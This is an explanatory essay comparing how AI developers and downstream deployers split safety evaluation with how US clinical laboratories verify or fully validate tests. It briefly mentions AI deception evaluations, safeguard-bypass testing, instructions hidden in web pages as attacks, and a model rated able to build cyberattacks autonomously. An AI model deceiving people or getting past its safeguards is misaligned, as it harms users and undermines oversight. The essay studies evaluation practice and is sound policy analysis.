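# Dividing safety evaluation work between frontier AI developers and downstream deployers

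## Who builds, adapts and deploys a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, such as summarising text or writing computer code, and other companies can build it into their products. Developing a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Few companies can afford that, so most organisations that want such a model get one from a supplier and adapt it to a job the supplier may never have considered. The supplier and the organisation adapting the model each know things about the risks that the other does not, which raises the question of who should test what for safety.

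### Developer, modifier and deployer

Suppose a software company sells hospitals a tool for summarising doctors' notes. It pays for access to a model that another firm trained, writes instructions that describe a good summary, and connects the model to the hospital's records. The firm that trained and supplies the model is the developer. The software company is a modifier, because it changes a supplied model or the system around it. The hospital is the deployer, because it puts the finished product into use.

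*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing chain of this kind, behind a note-summarising tool at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. OpenAI trained the underlying model, GPT-4. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, supplied the tool and gave the model one fixed set of instructions for every site. The hospital system then ran its own check before deployment. In August and September 2024, ten physicians tried the tool on recent patient records and commented in their own words on 147 summaries. The comments included 71 positive remarks, 46 reports of missing information and 5 of false information. In one case, a cardiology note recorded severe narrowing of a heart valve, but the summary described it as moderate. The tool ran on the March 2023 version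 of GPT-4, so these counts are a poor guide to current products, though the arrangement of companies is much less dated.

One organisation can hold two roles. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, built their own summariser on a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o (*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, 2026). If their hospital put it into use, the hospital would be both modifier and deployer. OpenAI is both developer and deployer when it runs ChatGPT on its own models. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, describes a trend towards single firms that cover everything from computing power to the end user. That may make it easier to say who is accountable, but outsiders can see less.

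Authors use different terms for these roles. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, call those who modify a model "downstream developers". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses "deployer" for firms that customise a model. The EU's AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains.

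Too many people and organisations modify models for any developer to examine each resulting product by hand. Williams and colleagues cite a count of over 900,000 models on Hugging Face, a public library of models, many of them apparently altered versions of earlier ones. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which permits modifications, grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to 18,000 during 2023.

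### Kinds of adaptation, from shallow to deep

Adaptation means any change a company makes to fit a model to a particular use. The kinds below are ordered roughly from changes to the surface of the product to changes to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output.

1. System instructions are standing text that the model receives along with every request. Epic's fixed prompt is an example. Kahl and colleagues suspect that it caused some of the omissions, since emergency physicians and primary care doctors look for different things in a chart.

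2. Retrieved documents are material that software looks up and adds to the request. With instructions alone, Golchini and colleagues found that GPT-4o confused past events with the patient's current visit. They had software find the three most similar earlier cases, each with a summary by a physician, and insert them as examples. They later added a guide to medical abbreviations.

3. Tools and agent software let the model act as well as write. Engineers use the word "scaffolding" for the code that connects a model to a web browser, a memory or other programs and lets it plan over many steps. A notes tool with scaffolding might open further charts by itself, or draft a referral.

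4. Changed filters alter the separate software that blocks harmful inputs and outputs. Microsoft lets every customer for the models it sells through its Azure cloud adjust how severe content must be before the filter acts. Turning a filter partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval, and only some customers may apply. A hospital can have good reason to ask. In *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, researchers sent 200 clinical notes to GPT-4 through Azure and got no usable answer for 3 of them because of the filter. Violence and self-harm are ordinary subjects in an emergency department.

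5. Fine-tuning through the developer's service changes the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The modifier uploads the data, and the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. This route is narrowing at one large supplier. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026, and will accept no new jobs from existing customers from January 6, 2027.

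6. Fine-tuning of downloaded weights takes place on hardware that the modifier controls. It is possible only where a developer has published the weights, and the developer then has little or no view of what happens to them. Nor can it recall the products that others build.

Depth in this sense measures how far a change reaches into the model, and it is only loosely related to risk. Williams and colleagues report an analysis by Davidson and colleagues of techniques for improving a model after its main training, including prompting, tools and scaffolding. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. A modifier can therefore give users a system considerably more capable than the original model without changing its weights.

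Most deployers seem to adapt models only lightly. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that build AI agents and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use. They found that 70% of teams prompted an off-the-shelf model without training its weights. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 17 used closed models, whose weights the developer keeps. The researchers recruited participants between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, so the percentages are rough. A single product may also rely on more than one developer, since 59% of the deployed systems combined several models, in some cases from suppliers with different specialities, such as a speech model paired with a language model.

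A product can also change when its modifier does nothing. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, partly so that customers can test the replacement. It withdrew the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from its own service on March 26, 2026, two months after the San Diego evaluation appeared in print.

### Four kinds of safety evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm if someone directed it to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's internal scale. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

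An evaluation of a model's tendencies measures what the model does when it has some choice in how to act. Anthropic, another large developer, ran an automated evaluation of this kind on its Claude Mythos 5 model. The evaluation covered deception and cooperation with misuse by users, and Anthropic judged the level of such behaviour to be low.

Safeguard testing measures how hard it is to get past the protections around a model, such as filters and trained refusals. Anthropic's 2026 releases illustrate how this differs from capability testing. Anthropic offered one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, blocks high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to a small number of trusted partners. Both have the same underlying capability, so what a member of the public can extract from Fable 5 depends on how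 well its safeguards work.

The ten physicians in San Diego were doing application testing, which measures how a finished product behaves in the setting where people will use it. A summary that leaves out a transplant work-up is a safety failure in a clinic, and a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks would not reveal it.

### Who has the access, the skill and the knowledge of the setting

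In their voluntary guidance, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, say that an organisation should take on the risk tasks for which it has enough information and capability to act, or substantially more than others in the chain. This principle divides the four kinds of evaluation roughly as follows.

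| Evaluation | Access it needs | Skill it needs | Knowledge of the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | The model without its safeguards: developer | Specialists in fields such as biology and cyberattack: developer and outside testers | Little |
| The model's own tendencies | The model, and ideally its training record: developer | Researchers who study model behaviour: developer and outside testers | Some, since instructions and tools vary: modifier |
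| Strength of safeguards | The protections themselves: developer, plus the modifier for any it adds or loosens | People practised at breaking protections: mostly developer | Some: modifier |
| Behaviour in an application | The finished product and realistic cases: modifier and deployer | Experts in the job, such as physicians: deployer | A great deal: deployer |

Barrett and colleagues assign developers the tests that need direct access to the model or its training data, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. They say downstream companies should establish the context of their own use, ask the developer for any information they lack, and report serious faults upstream. The 2024 workshop divided the work similarly, naming model providers as the primary actors for safety and misuse evaluations and giving adapters and application developers a secondary role. Outside testers can supply some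 of the specialist skill. METR, an independent evaluation group, tested Claude Fable 5.1 for its ability to automate AI research, and Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment of low risk.

Technical skill and knowledge of the setting tend to sit in different companies. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes, yet they customise the model for the places where harm occurs. Pan and colleagues found that 75% of teams did without formal benchmarks, meaning standard sets of test questions with scores. The researchers attributed this largely to a shortage of benchmarks that fit the work, which suggests that lack of skill was not the main reason. They also found that 74% of the deployed systems depended mainly on human judgement, which may well be better than benchmarks for evaluating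 a clinical tool. Epic required the San Diego physicians to give structured feedback on each summary, and some summaries they marked as positive still drew criticism in their free-text comments.

Some failures escape the usual tests of both the developer and the deployer. *Beyond Her* (2026), on role-play companion apps, notes that developers' published evaluations rarely examine how safety varies when a system prompt gives the model a persona. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues more broadly that evaluators look at the model or the deployed application and miss the components in between and their interactions. The San Diego tool had a fault of this sort, caused by a processing limit and long clinical notes, neither of which would have looked like a safety problem alone. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (fragments of words) at a time, and clinical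 notes have grown so long that in some cases it could summarise only two of them.

There is a case against asking much of downstream companies. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes a way to test applications but acknowledges that this may shift the burden away from developers, and says it should complement the developers' own evaluations. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end users, who lack practical control. In the clinical example, Kahl and colleagues write that the physician must verify each summary and would be liable for acting on an error, but they add that missing information is harder to detect than false information. A doctor who has to reread the whole chart to find an omission gains little from the summary.

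A company that fine-tunes a model holds training data that the developer may never have examined, and Barrett and colleagues suggest that the company should consider following the guidance for developers if it changes the model substantially. Its ability to do so depends partly on access. Williams and colleagues think that a modifier with the weights may be better equipped to find and reduce new risks than one who fine-tunes through a developer's service. This suggests a duty to test that grows with the change a company makes, and US clinical laboratories already follow a rule like this. A laboratory that runs a government-cleared test exactly as the manufacturer supplies it need only confirm on site that the test performs as claimed (verification), while one that modifies the test must establish its performance from its own evidence, which amounts to full validation.

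## How clinical laboratories divide verification from full validation

The rule for laboratories is a single section of the Code of Federal Regulations, 42 CFR 493.1253. It is part of the regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which apply to almost every US facility that tests human specimens to guide patient care. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces these regulations, and its inspectors work from the *State Operations Manual Appendix C* (2025), which pairs each requirement with guidance on how to meet it. A separate agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether a manufacturer may sell a test.

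Whether a new test calls for verification or full validation, the laboratory must finish the work before it reports any patient's result.

### Verifying an unmodified test

A high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) in the blood usually means that the thyroid gland is underactive, and a low level usually means that it is overactive. A laboratory that buys a cleared TSH test, for example, has to check four properties, which CMS's brochure for laboratories, *Verification of Performance Specifications*, describes.

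- Accuracy is how close a result comes to the true value. The laboratory can measure samples whose TSH content it already knows. It can also split patients' specimens and compare its results with those from a method that others have shown to be accurate.
- Precision is how well repeated measurements of one specimen agree. The laboratory repeats the test within a run, on different days and with different staff, although a fully automated analyser can skip the comparison between staff.
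- The reportable range is the span of values over which the laboratory has shown its measurements to be accurate. If it has checked TSH up to 90 units and a patient's result comes out at 120, it may report only "greater than 90". Otherwise it must dilute the specimen and measure again, or send it to another laboratory.
- The reference interval, or normal values, is the range of results to expect in a given population, such as the middle 95% of healthy people.

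For accuracy, precision and range, the laboratory must show that its own figures are comparable to the manufacturer's. For the reference interval, it must judge whether the manufacturer's interval suits its patients. TSH levels vary with age, so a children's hospital could be wrong to adopt an interval drawn from healthy adults even if its analyser works perfectly.

The manufacturer may supply a written procedure and suitable samples, but laboratory staff must take part and the laboratory's director must approve the results. CMS also requires a separate verification for each instrument, even if a hospital owns several of the same make and model, and for an identical machine on loan during a repair. After moving an analyser to another room, the laboratory must check that the move has not affected its performance. These checks add to the manufacturer's evidence that the design can work by showing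 that each machine works where it is installed, with the staff who use it.

Some tests need neither verification nor full validation. CLIA waives most requirements for very simple tests, such as urine dipsticks, home-style glucose meters and colour-change pregnancy tests. Under *Laboratory Requirements* in the eCFR, the online edition of the regulations, a test can qualify if the FDA has cleared it for home use, if its method makes errors very unlikely, or if a mistake would pose no reasonable risk of harm. A laboratory that runs only waived tests needs a certificate and has to follow the manufacturer's instructions, so it cannot adapt the tests.

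### Establishing the performance of a modified or in-house test

Full validation applies when a laboratory modifies a cleared test, develops its own test, or uses a standard textbook method. It also applies when a manufacturer provides no performance figures for the laboratory to verify.

The laboratory must again deal with accuracy, precision, reportable range and reference interval, but without a manufacturer's claim to aim at. The director and a clinical consultant decide what level of performance is adequate for the doctors who order the test. The regulation then adds further properties:

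- Analytical sensitivity is the smallest amount that the test can distinguish from none at all. It matters for TSH because doctors need to tell a low level from a nearly absent one. (In medicine "sensitivity" more often means the share of sick people whom a test correctly identifies, which is a different quantity.)
- Analytical specificity is the extent to which the test measures the intended substance and nothing else. TSH shares part of its structure with several other hormones, and a poor test could react to those as well.
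- Interfering substances are things in a specimen that distort the result. Burst blood cells, fat in the blood and some medicines can all do so.
- The last item covers any other property that the test needs in order to perform properly. For a laboratory that receives specimens by courier, this might include how long TSH remains stable in the tube.

A laboratory can use existing evidence for some items. CMS let laboratories document interfering substances from product information, published research or their own experiments. A laboratory that has modified a test may also keep the manufacturer's lower limit of measurement if it shows that the change has not affected that limit.

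Almost all of these are properties of the measurement. A laboratory could satisfy the named items with a precise and accurate test for a substance that has little to do with the disease. The FDA examines clinical validity, which is whether a result corresponds to a patient's condition, when it reviews a manufacturer's test.

### What counts as a modification

Under the inspectors' code D5423, CMS defines "modified by the laboratory" as any change to a test that could affect its performance specifications. The word "could" sets a low threshold. A laboratory that lengthens an incubation time cannot skip full validation by assuming the extra minutes are harmless, because it needs the validation study to find out.

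The manual's dozen examples include changes to specimen handling, incubation time or temperature, dilution, and calibration material, as well as leaving out a step or moving the cutoff, the value at which a result turns from negative to positive. Many of these changes involve no new equipment. But the eCFR defines a test system as its instructions together with the instruments, chemicals and supplies, so a laboratory that departs from the instructions has changed the test.

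A change of intended use counts too, if it could affect the test's performance or clinical usefulness. CMS's examples are testing urine when the manufacturer specified plasma, reporting a number when the test was designed to give a yes or no, and screening people with a test meant for diagnosis.

In the screening example, the laboratory may have made no physical changes. Suppose a test correctly flags 95% of people who have a disease and correctly clears 95% of those who do not. If the laboratory tests 10,000 patients with suspicious symptoms, half of whom have the disease, 4,750 of the 5,000 positive results will be right. If it offers the same test to 10,000 members of the public, of whom 100 have the disease, the test will flag 95 people who have it and 495 who do not, so only about 16% of the positive results will be right. CMS warns that the manufacturer's clinical data do not support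 this kind of "off-label" use.

There are a few exceptions. The FDA sometimes clears one company's chemicals for use on another company's instrument. A laboratory using that combination has not modified the test, though it must still verify the test. The same applies to chemicals so routine that the FDA does not require their makers to notify it before sale. Reconditioned analyser parts are also acceptable if they pass the reconditioning company's inspection and return to the laboratory that sent them. In each case, someone other than the laboratory has already vouched for the substitution or judged it too minor to need review.

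A modification can also change who may run the test. CLIA divides tests that are not waived into moderate and high complexity. The FDA scores each commercial test from 1 to 3 on seven criteria, such as the training the operator needs and the judgement needed to interpret the result, and a total of 12 or less means moderate complexity. The score applies only to the test as its manufacturer designed it, so a moderate-complexity test becomes uncategorised when modified and counts as high complexity by default. The laboratory then needs a general supervisor, which moderate-complexity testing does not require, and its director and testing staff must meet different qualifications. These staffing requirements may deter a small clinic from modifying a test more than the validation study does.

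### One hormone test by both routes

Suppose a hospital laboratory buys an automated TSH analyser that the FDA has cleared for adults. The laboratory could use the analyser as supplied, or halve the volume of each blood specimen so that it can test infants. CMS gives a reduced specimen volume as an example of a modification, and testing infants also takes the analyser outside its cleared use.

The regulation does not set a number of samples for either route, and CMS leaves that decision to the director and the technical staff. The plans below illustrate what a careful director might choose.

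| Property | As supplied, for adults (verification) | Half volume, for infants (full validation) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20 split specimens | 40 split specimens across the whole range |
| Precision | 2 control samples, 5 times a day for 5 days: 50 results | 2 control samples, 4 times a day for 20 days: 160 results |
| Reportable range | 3 known levels, twice each: 6 results | 5 known levels, 3 times each: 15 results |
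| Analytical sensitivity | None | 60 blank and 60 very low samples |
| Interfering substances | None | 5 substances, each in 2 specimens, with untreated copies: 20 results |
| Reference interval | 20 healthy adults | 120 healthy infants |
| Total | 96 results | 475 results |

On these assumptions, full validation takes about five times as many measurements as verification. The difference in effort is larger, because someone has to design the study and find the infants. The verification total could also be smaller, since CMS allows laboratories to use the same set of samples for accuracy, precision and range.

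Clinical laboratories commonly use about 20 specimens to verify a reference interval and about 120 to establish one, figures they usually trace to guidance from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute. The interval normally leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of healthy people, which is three people at each end in a sample of 120. With a much smaller sample, each limit would depend on one or two unusual individuals.

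A laboratory can do a rougher check with 20 specimens. It usually accepts the manufacturer's interval if no more than 2 of the 20 results fall outside it. When the interval fits, 5% of healthy local people fall outside it, and the laboratory will wrongly reject it about 8% of the time. But even if 15% fall outside, the interval will still pass about 40% of the time. Verification of this size can therefore catch a badly unsuitable interval but will often miss a moderately unsuitable one. It is reasonable only because the manufacturer has already done the larger study.

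### Checks that continue after the first result

Whether it verified the test or fully validated it, the laboratory uses the findings to decide how to check the test from then on. For a test that gives a number, the laboratory must normally run two control samples of different known concentrations each day it tests patients. The controls must go through the whole process, as a patient's specimen would. An analyser's electronic self-check does not count because it examines only part of that process.

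Calibration matches an instrument's signal to known amounts of a substance. The laboratory must confirm the calibration at least every six months, using a low, a middle and a high value. It must also do this after a complete change of chemicals, after the replacement of a critical part, or when the controls drift and nothing else explains it. CMS exempts factory-calibrated instruments and accepts some kinds of frequent control testing as sufficient.

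Instead of following the standard schedule of controls, a laboratory can write an individualised quality control plan. The laboratory assesses what could go wrong with five elements: the specimen, the test system, the chemicals, the surroundings and the staff. It then sets its own frequency of checks, which cannot be less strict than the manufacturer's instructions. It cannot rely on the manufacturer's data alone, and must have data from its own site and staff showing that the test is stable enough for the chosen schedule. Manufacturers offer templates for these plans, but CMS warns that manufacturers' information "is not sufficient in and of itself". If one of the five elements changes, the director must consider whether to revise the plan. After a failure, the laboratory must work out which patients were affected, and inspectors ask whether it has reviewed every result since the last acceptable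 control.

In proficiency testing, an approved outside programme sends the same samples to many laboratories, which do not know the contents, and grades their results. For a test that gives a number, the programme may take the correct answer from a reference method or from the average of the participants' results after removing outliers. Under the rules in eCFR, a laboratory that fails on the same substance in two consecutive events, or in two out of three, has participated unsuccessfully.

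Comparing laboratories with the average of all participants can reveal an outlier, but not a mistake they all share. In one such case, high doses of biotin, a common vitamin supplement, distorted the results of certain tests that use biotin in their chemistry. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024) credits the discovery to fault reports from several manufacturers. The investigation led to the redesign of several commercial tests. The FDA could not tell whether tests that laboratories had developed themselves had the same flaw, because no reliable list of those tests existed.

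### The dispute over who should review in-house tests

Under CLIA, the laboratory designs a full validation, carries it out and decides whether the outcome is good enough. No outside body has to approve the validation before the laboratory reports patients' results, though inspectors can examine the records afterwards. New York State reviews many laboratories' tests in advance under its own programme.

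A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. The FDA held that such tests are medical devices and that a 1976 law gave it power to review them as it reviews manufacturers' products. It chose not to use that power for most of them. It explained that in 1976 laboratories mostly made these tests in small numbers for local patients, and the specialists who ran them often worked in the same institution as the patient's doctor. By 2024 large companies were running them in very high volumes on specimens from across the country, often to diagnose cancer or choose a treatment.

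In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to end this leniency in five stages over four years. Laboratories would first have had to report faults and keep complaint files. Advance review would have come last, starting with the riskiest tests. The agency planned lighter requirements for several groups of tests, including those already in use and those New York had approved.

The FDA argued that CLIA was no substitute for its own oversight, because CLIA inspectors look at how a laboratory operates and pay less attention to whether its tests are well designed. The agency also had evidence of poor validation from New York, which reported that more than half of laboratories' original applications could not be approved because of problems such as design flaws and inadequate validation data. During the COVID-19 emergency, FDA staff found that many laboratories did not know what a proper validation involved.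 The agency estimated that the rule would bring benefits of about $3.5 billion a year, mostly from avoiding harm to patients, at a cost of about $1.3 billion.

Laboratories objected that the rule would delay new tests and force them to offer fewer, so some patients would go without. Their trade groups also said CLIA already regulated these tests successfully, as the trade news site MedTech Dive reported. The argument about access has some force, since the FDA itself accepted that laboratories might withdraw good tests if it demanded full compliance for every test on the market, and that tests for small groups of patients might never earn back the cost of review.

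The American Clinical Laboratory Association, one of those trade groups, sued the FDA. On March 31, 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down the whole rule, holding that the agency had exceeded its legal authority. The judge did not base the decision on how well the tests work. On September 19, 2025, the FDA removed the rule's wording from its regulations in a notice titled *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025).

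In that notice, the FDA reversed its earlier estimates, adjusted them for inflation, and calculated that removing the rule would save about $1.4 billion a year but forgo benefits of about $3.7 billion. It added that the removal might still do more good than harm because the ranges around these figures overlap, and that it had put no value on any effect on innovation. The overlap is considerable, since the low estimate for forgone benefits is about $1.0 billion and the high estimate for savings is about $3.9 billion.

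### How accurate in-house tests are

The best-known comparison concerns three genes, BRAF, EGFR and KRAS, in which mutations help doctors choose cancer drugs. *Comparison of Laboratory-Developed Tests and FDA-Approved Assays* (Kim, Bartley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 6,897 responses to proficiency tests run by the College of American Pathologists. Laboratory-developed and FDA-approved tests both gave the right answer more than 97% of the time, and small differences on rare mutations did not consistently favour either kind.

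More than 60% of the participants who used an approved test reported adapting it to accept more types of specimen, to work with a different minimum share of tumour cells, or to use other instruments. Each change turned the approved test into a laboratory-developed one, so the study is hard to read as a comparison of modified and unmodified products. Modification was normal practice in this field, and the heavier duty of full validation applied to most of the laboratories that had bought an approved test.

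*Performance comparison of different analytic methods* reanalyzed the same 6,897 responses by product. Of 26 commercial kits, 23 were more than 95% accurate, and laboratory-developed tests reported without a kit name were at least 96.8% accurate. Because it used the same responses, this analysis does not independently confirm the first.

The FDA preferred a different study, a pilot that sent samples to 19 laboratories and compared the laboratories' own tests with an approved one. Only 7 of the 19 reported every mutation correctly. Zehir, Nardi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the pilot in *SPOT/Dx Pilot Reanalysis and College of American Pathologists Proficiency Testing* and raised that number to 8. They found that the laboratories had detected 716 of 740 mutations that change a single letter of the genetic code (96.8%) and 129 of 159 mutations that change several letters (81.1%), which are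 rare.

Both sides were describing much the same results. A laboratory that missed one mutation out of many counted as a failure in the FDA's tally but hardly affected the overall detection rate. The rare mutations accounted for 30 of the 54 misses, although they made up less than a fifth of the total. Self-validation is plausibly weaker for these mutations, since a laboratory may struggle to find enough specimens to test itself on. This weakness also seems fixable. In the College's regular programme, laboratories detected the rarer kind 91.8% of the time between 2019 and 2022, and detected five such mutations 97.3% of the time in 2022 alone. Zehir and colleagues concluded that the pilot should not guide policy on all tests of this type.

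The favourable results warrant caution because the College represents pathologists and members of its own committee analysed its data. Laboratories also know when they are handling a proficiency sample and may take extra care, and the results cover only a handful of well-studied cancer genes. New York's figures cover a much wider variety of tests, but they describe laboratories' initial applications, before any corrections, so they probably overstate the problems in tests that patients receive. The cancer-gene results still show that laboratories can modify a test, validate it themselves and reach high accuracy, at least where an outside programme keeps sending them samples with known answers. For tests without such a programme, New York's rejections are more relevant, and they suggest that many laboratories' first attempts at full validation are inadequate.

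## What the developer's evaluation establishes and what reaches the deployer

A laboratory that verifies a TSH test compares its results with the package insert, the manufacturer's leaflet stating how the test performs. Federal labelling rules specify what the insert must cover. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is the system card, a report, sometimes hundreds of pages long, that a developer publishes with a new model. Developers that offer weights for download usually attach a shorter document called a model card. A deployer can only verify claims that someone has made, so these documents limit what it can check locally.

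### Package inserts and system cards

The note-summarising tool in San Diego ran on GPT-4, for which OpenAI published a system card in 2023. In an internal test directly relevant to summaries, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was 29 percentage points better than its latest GPT-3.5 model at not adding information absent from the source text. The card gave the improvement but not the underlying rates, so a hospital that measured its own rate would have had nothing to compare it with. The figure also did not cover missing information, which the San Diego physicians reported far more often than false information.

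Current cards are longer and contain many more numbers. The table compares the main items in a package insert with what Anthropic and OpenAI typically report for a leading model.

| Item | Package insert for a TSH test | System card for a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Measuring TSH in adults' blood to help diagnose thyroid disease | Broad kinds of work, such as writing, coding and acting as an agent; a separate policy lists forbidden uses |
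| Performance figures | Precision at several concentrations; agreement with an established method; number of specimens | Scores on standard question sets; shares of harmful and harmless requests refused; success rates of attacks |
| Procedure | Fixed steps, controls and specimen types | The developer's own test settings; customers choose their own instructions and tools |
| Interfering substances | Named substances, with the concentrations tested | Mostly hostile inputs, such as instructions hidden in a web page |
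| Limitations | Patients and specimens for which a result may mislead | General faults, such as invented facts, and worrying behaviour seen in testing |
| Expected values | The normal range in a described group of healthy people | No equivalent |

The difference in procedure matters most for verification. The manufacturer's precision figure applies to a procedure that the laboratory will repeat exactly, whereas a developer's refusal rate applies to settings that almost every customer will change. The row on interfering substances matters in practice because developers concentrate on hostile inputs, out of worry about misuse, but the ordinary length of clinical notes interfered with the San Diego tool. A developer could hardly supply expected values for a clinic, because it would need to know how often doctors leave things out of their own summaries.

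A deployer could reproduce some of a card's results. Many standard question sets are public, and anyone with paid access to the model can run them. The score may differ if the deployer uses other settings, and a high score may be partly due to questions that appeared in the model's training data. A deployer can also try published attack methods on its own product. Developers keep most of their refusal test prompts private, so a deployer usually cannot rerun those tests and would have to write similar ones.

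Deployers largely cannot check the results about severe harm. Tests for dangerous capabilities need the model without its safeguards, so no hospital could check OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Studies of deception often depend on the raw text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had to negotiate with OpenAI for permission to read this text, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Both seem fair reasons to withhold information, but they leave deployers to take the most serious findings on trust.

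### How much developers disclose

Many models come with no published safety results. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, 31 releases had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model. Only 9 of those had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the remaining 13 had some disclosure but no matching result.

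These figures may overstate the problem a little. They go back to 2021, when few developers published such results, and they give minor and major versions equal weight. The companies may also have tested their models privately. But deployers can't verify private results, and results released after launch come too late for those that have already put the model into service.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 376 cards had some safety-specific content. Meta and Google wrote more of it than Alibaba, whose Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample. The amount of safety content had no meaningful relationship with the number of downloads, so popularity does not seem to lead developers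 to write better documentation.

These counts probably overstate the true coverage. The researchers searched each card for words linked to twelve kinds of risk, and 256 cards contained a word from the list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That list includes every word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that advertised a model's "reasoning capabilities" would have counted.

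Chae and colleagues criticize the cards on two points. Safety sections often consist of warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without saying what the developer tested or when the protections fail, so others have no test to reproduce. Developers also rarely disclose which other models they used in training. A company may train a model on text that a rival's model wrote, or have another model grade its answers, and the new model can pick up refusal habits or blind spots that its developer never chose. A modifier who does not know this history cannot tell where to look for problems.

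Their proposed "safety card" would record the following:

- the models and artificial training data that influenced this one, and how;
- how the developer trained it to behave safely, and whether people or another AI system supplied the feedback;
- what the model did when testers asked for something harmful directly, in a paraphrase, through role-play, by gradual escalation and with known tricks for defeating safeguards;
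- the size of the test set, who or what graded the answers, and the date;
- known failures, and what nobody has tested.

A sample entry on the card reads "Refuses 95% of direct requests", which a deployer could at least try to check. The card would apply only to one exact release, and anyone who fine-tuned the model would have to update or replace it.

The paper argues that even a good model card would not be enough, because it informs people without setting limits or assigning responsibility. It calls for each model to come with a standard acceptable-use policy and a licence that makes the policy binding. Only 106 of the 500 models had such a policy, and 61.4% used permissive licences. The most common was Apache 2.0, which grants such broad rights that a separate list of forbidden uses may have no legal force.

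The proposal has a gap as a basis for verification, because it makes benchmark scores optional and puts a model's history first. A modifier can use that history to decide which risks to look for, but a hospital cannot confirm it on site. The proposal also depends on developers reporting honestly. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest outside audits and checks by the websites that host models. Another objection is that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often burden companies without informing anyone. Chae and colleagues reply that the readers of a safety card are technically capable, which is plausible for the software company in the hospital example but much less so for the hospital.

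### What EU law makes developers pass on

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must let those companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties. According to the European Commission, it covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical specifications, what a company needs to integrate it, and information about the data used for training, testing and validation.

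Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum information in more detail. The list includes the largest input that the model accepts, so a company building something like the San Diego tool would have a right to know about an 8,192-token limit. A developer also has to describe the data it used for testing, but it does not have to report how the model performed on those tests or in any safety evaluation.

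The Code of Practice, a voluntary route to compliance that the Commission has assessed as adequate, turns these requirements into a documentation form. Each entry is marked for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. The form has no entry for safety results either. But developers who sign the Code agree to answer a downstream company's requests for further information it needs to understand the model, normally within 14 days. A company could ask for an error rate under this commitment, and the general duty to explain "limitations" would support the request, though the developer might answer only in general terms.

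Under the Act, safety results go mainly to the regulator. Developers must evaluate models with "systemic risk", test them against attack and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes that a model has this status if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Under the Code, developers publish a summary of their safety reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

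A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence need not supply the downstream documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. This exempts many of the smaller models that companies download and alter. Developers that are not exempt must supply the documentation only to the company that builds the system. The hospital would depend on what its software supplier chose to pass on, or on Article 13 of the Act, which will require makers of high-risk systems to state accuracy and known risks in their instructions for use. Those instructions would be much closer to a package insert, but the software company would have to produce the figures.

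Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching these obligations. For models placed on the EU market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

### Who vouches for the developer's results

A clinical laboratory reasonably relies on a manufacturer's clinical studies instead of repeating them, because the FDA has already examined the evidence and could have kept the test off the market.

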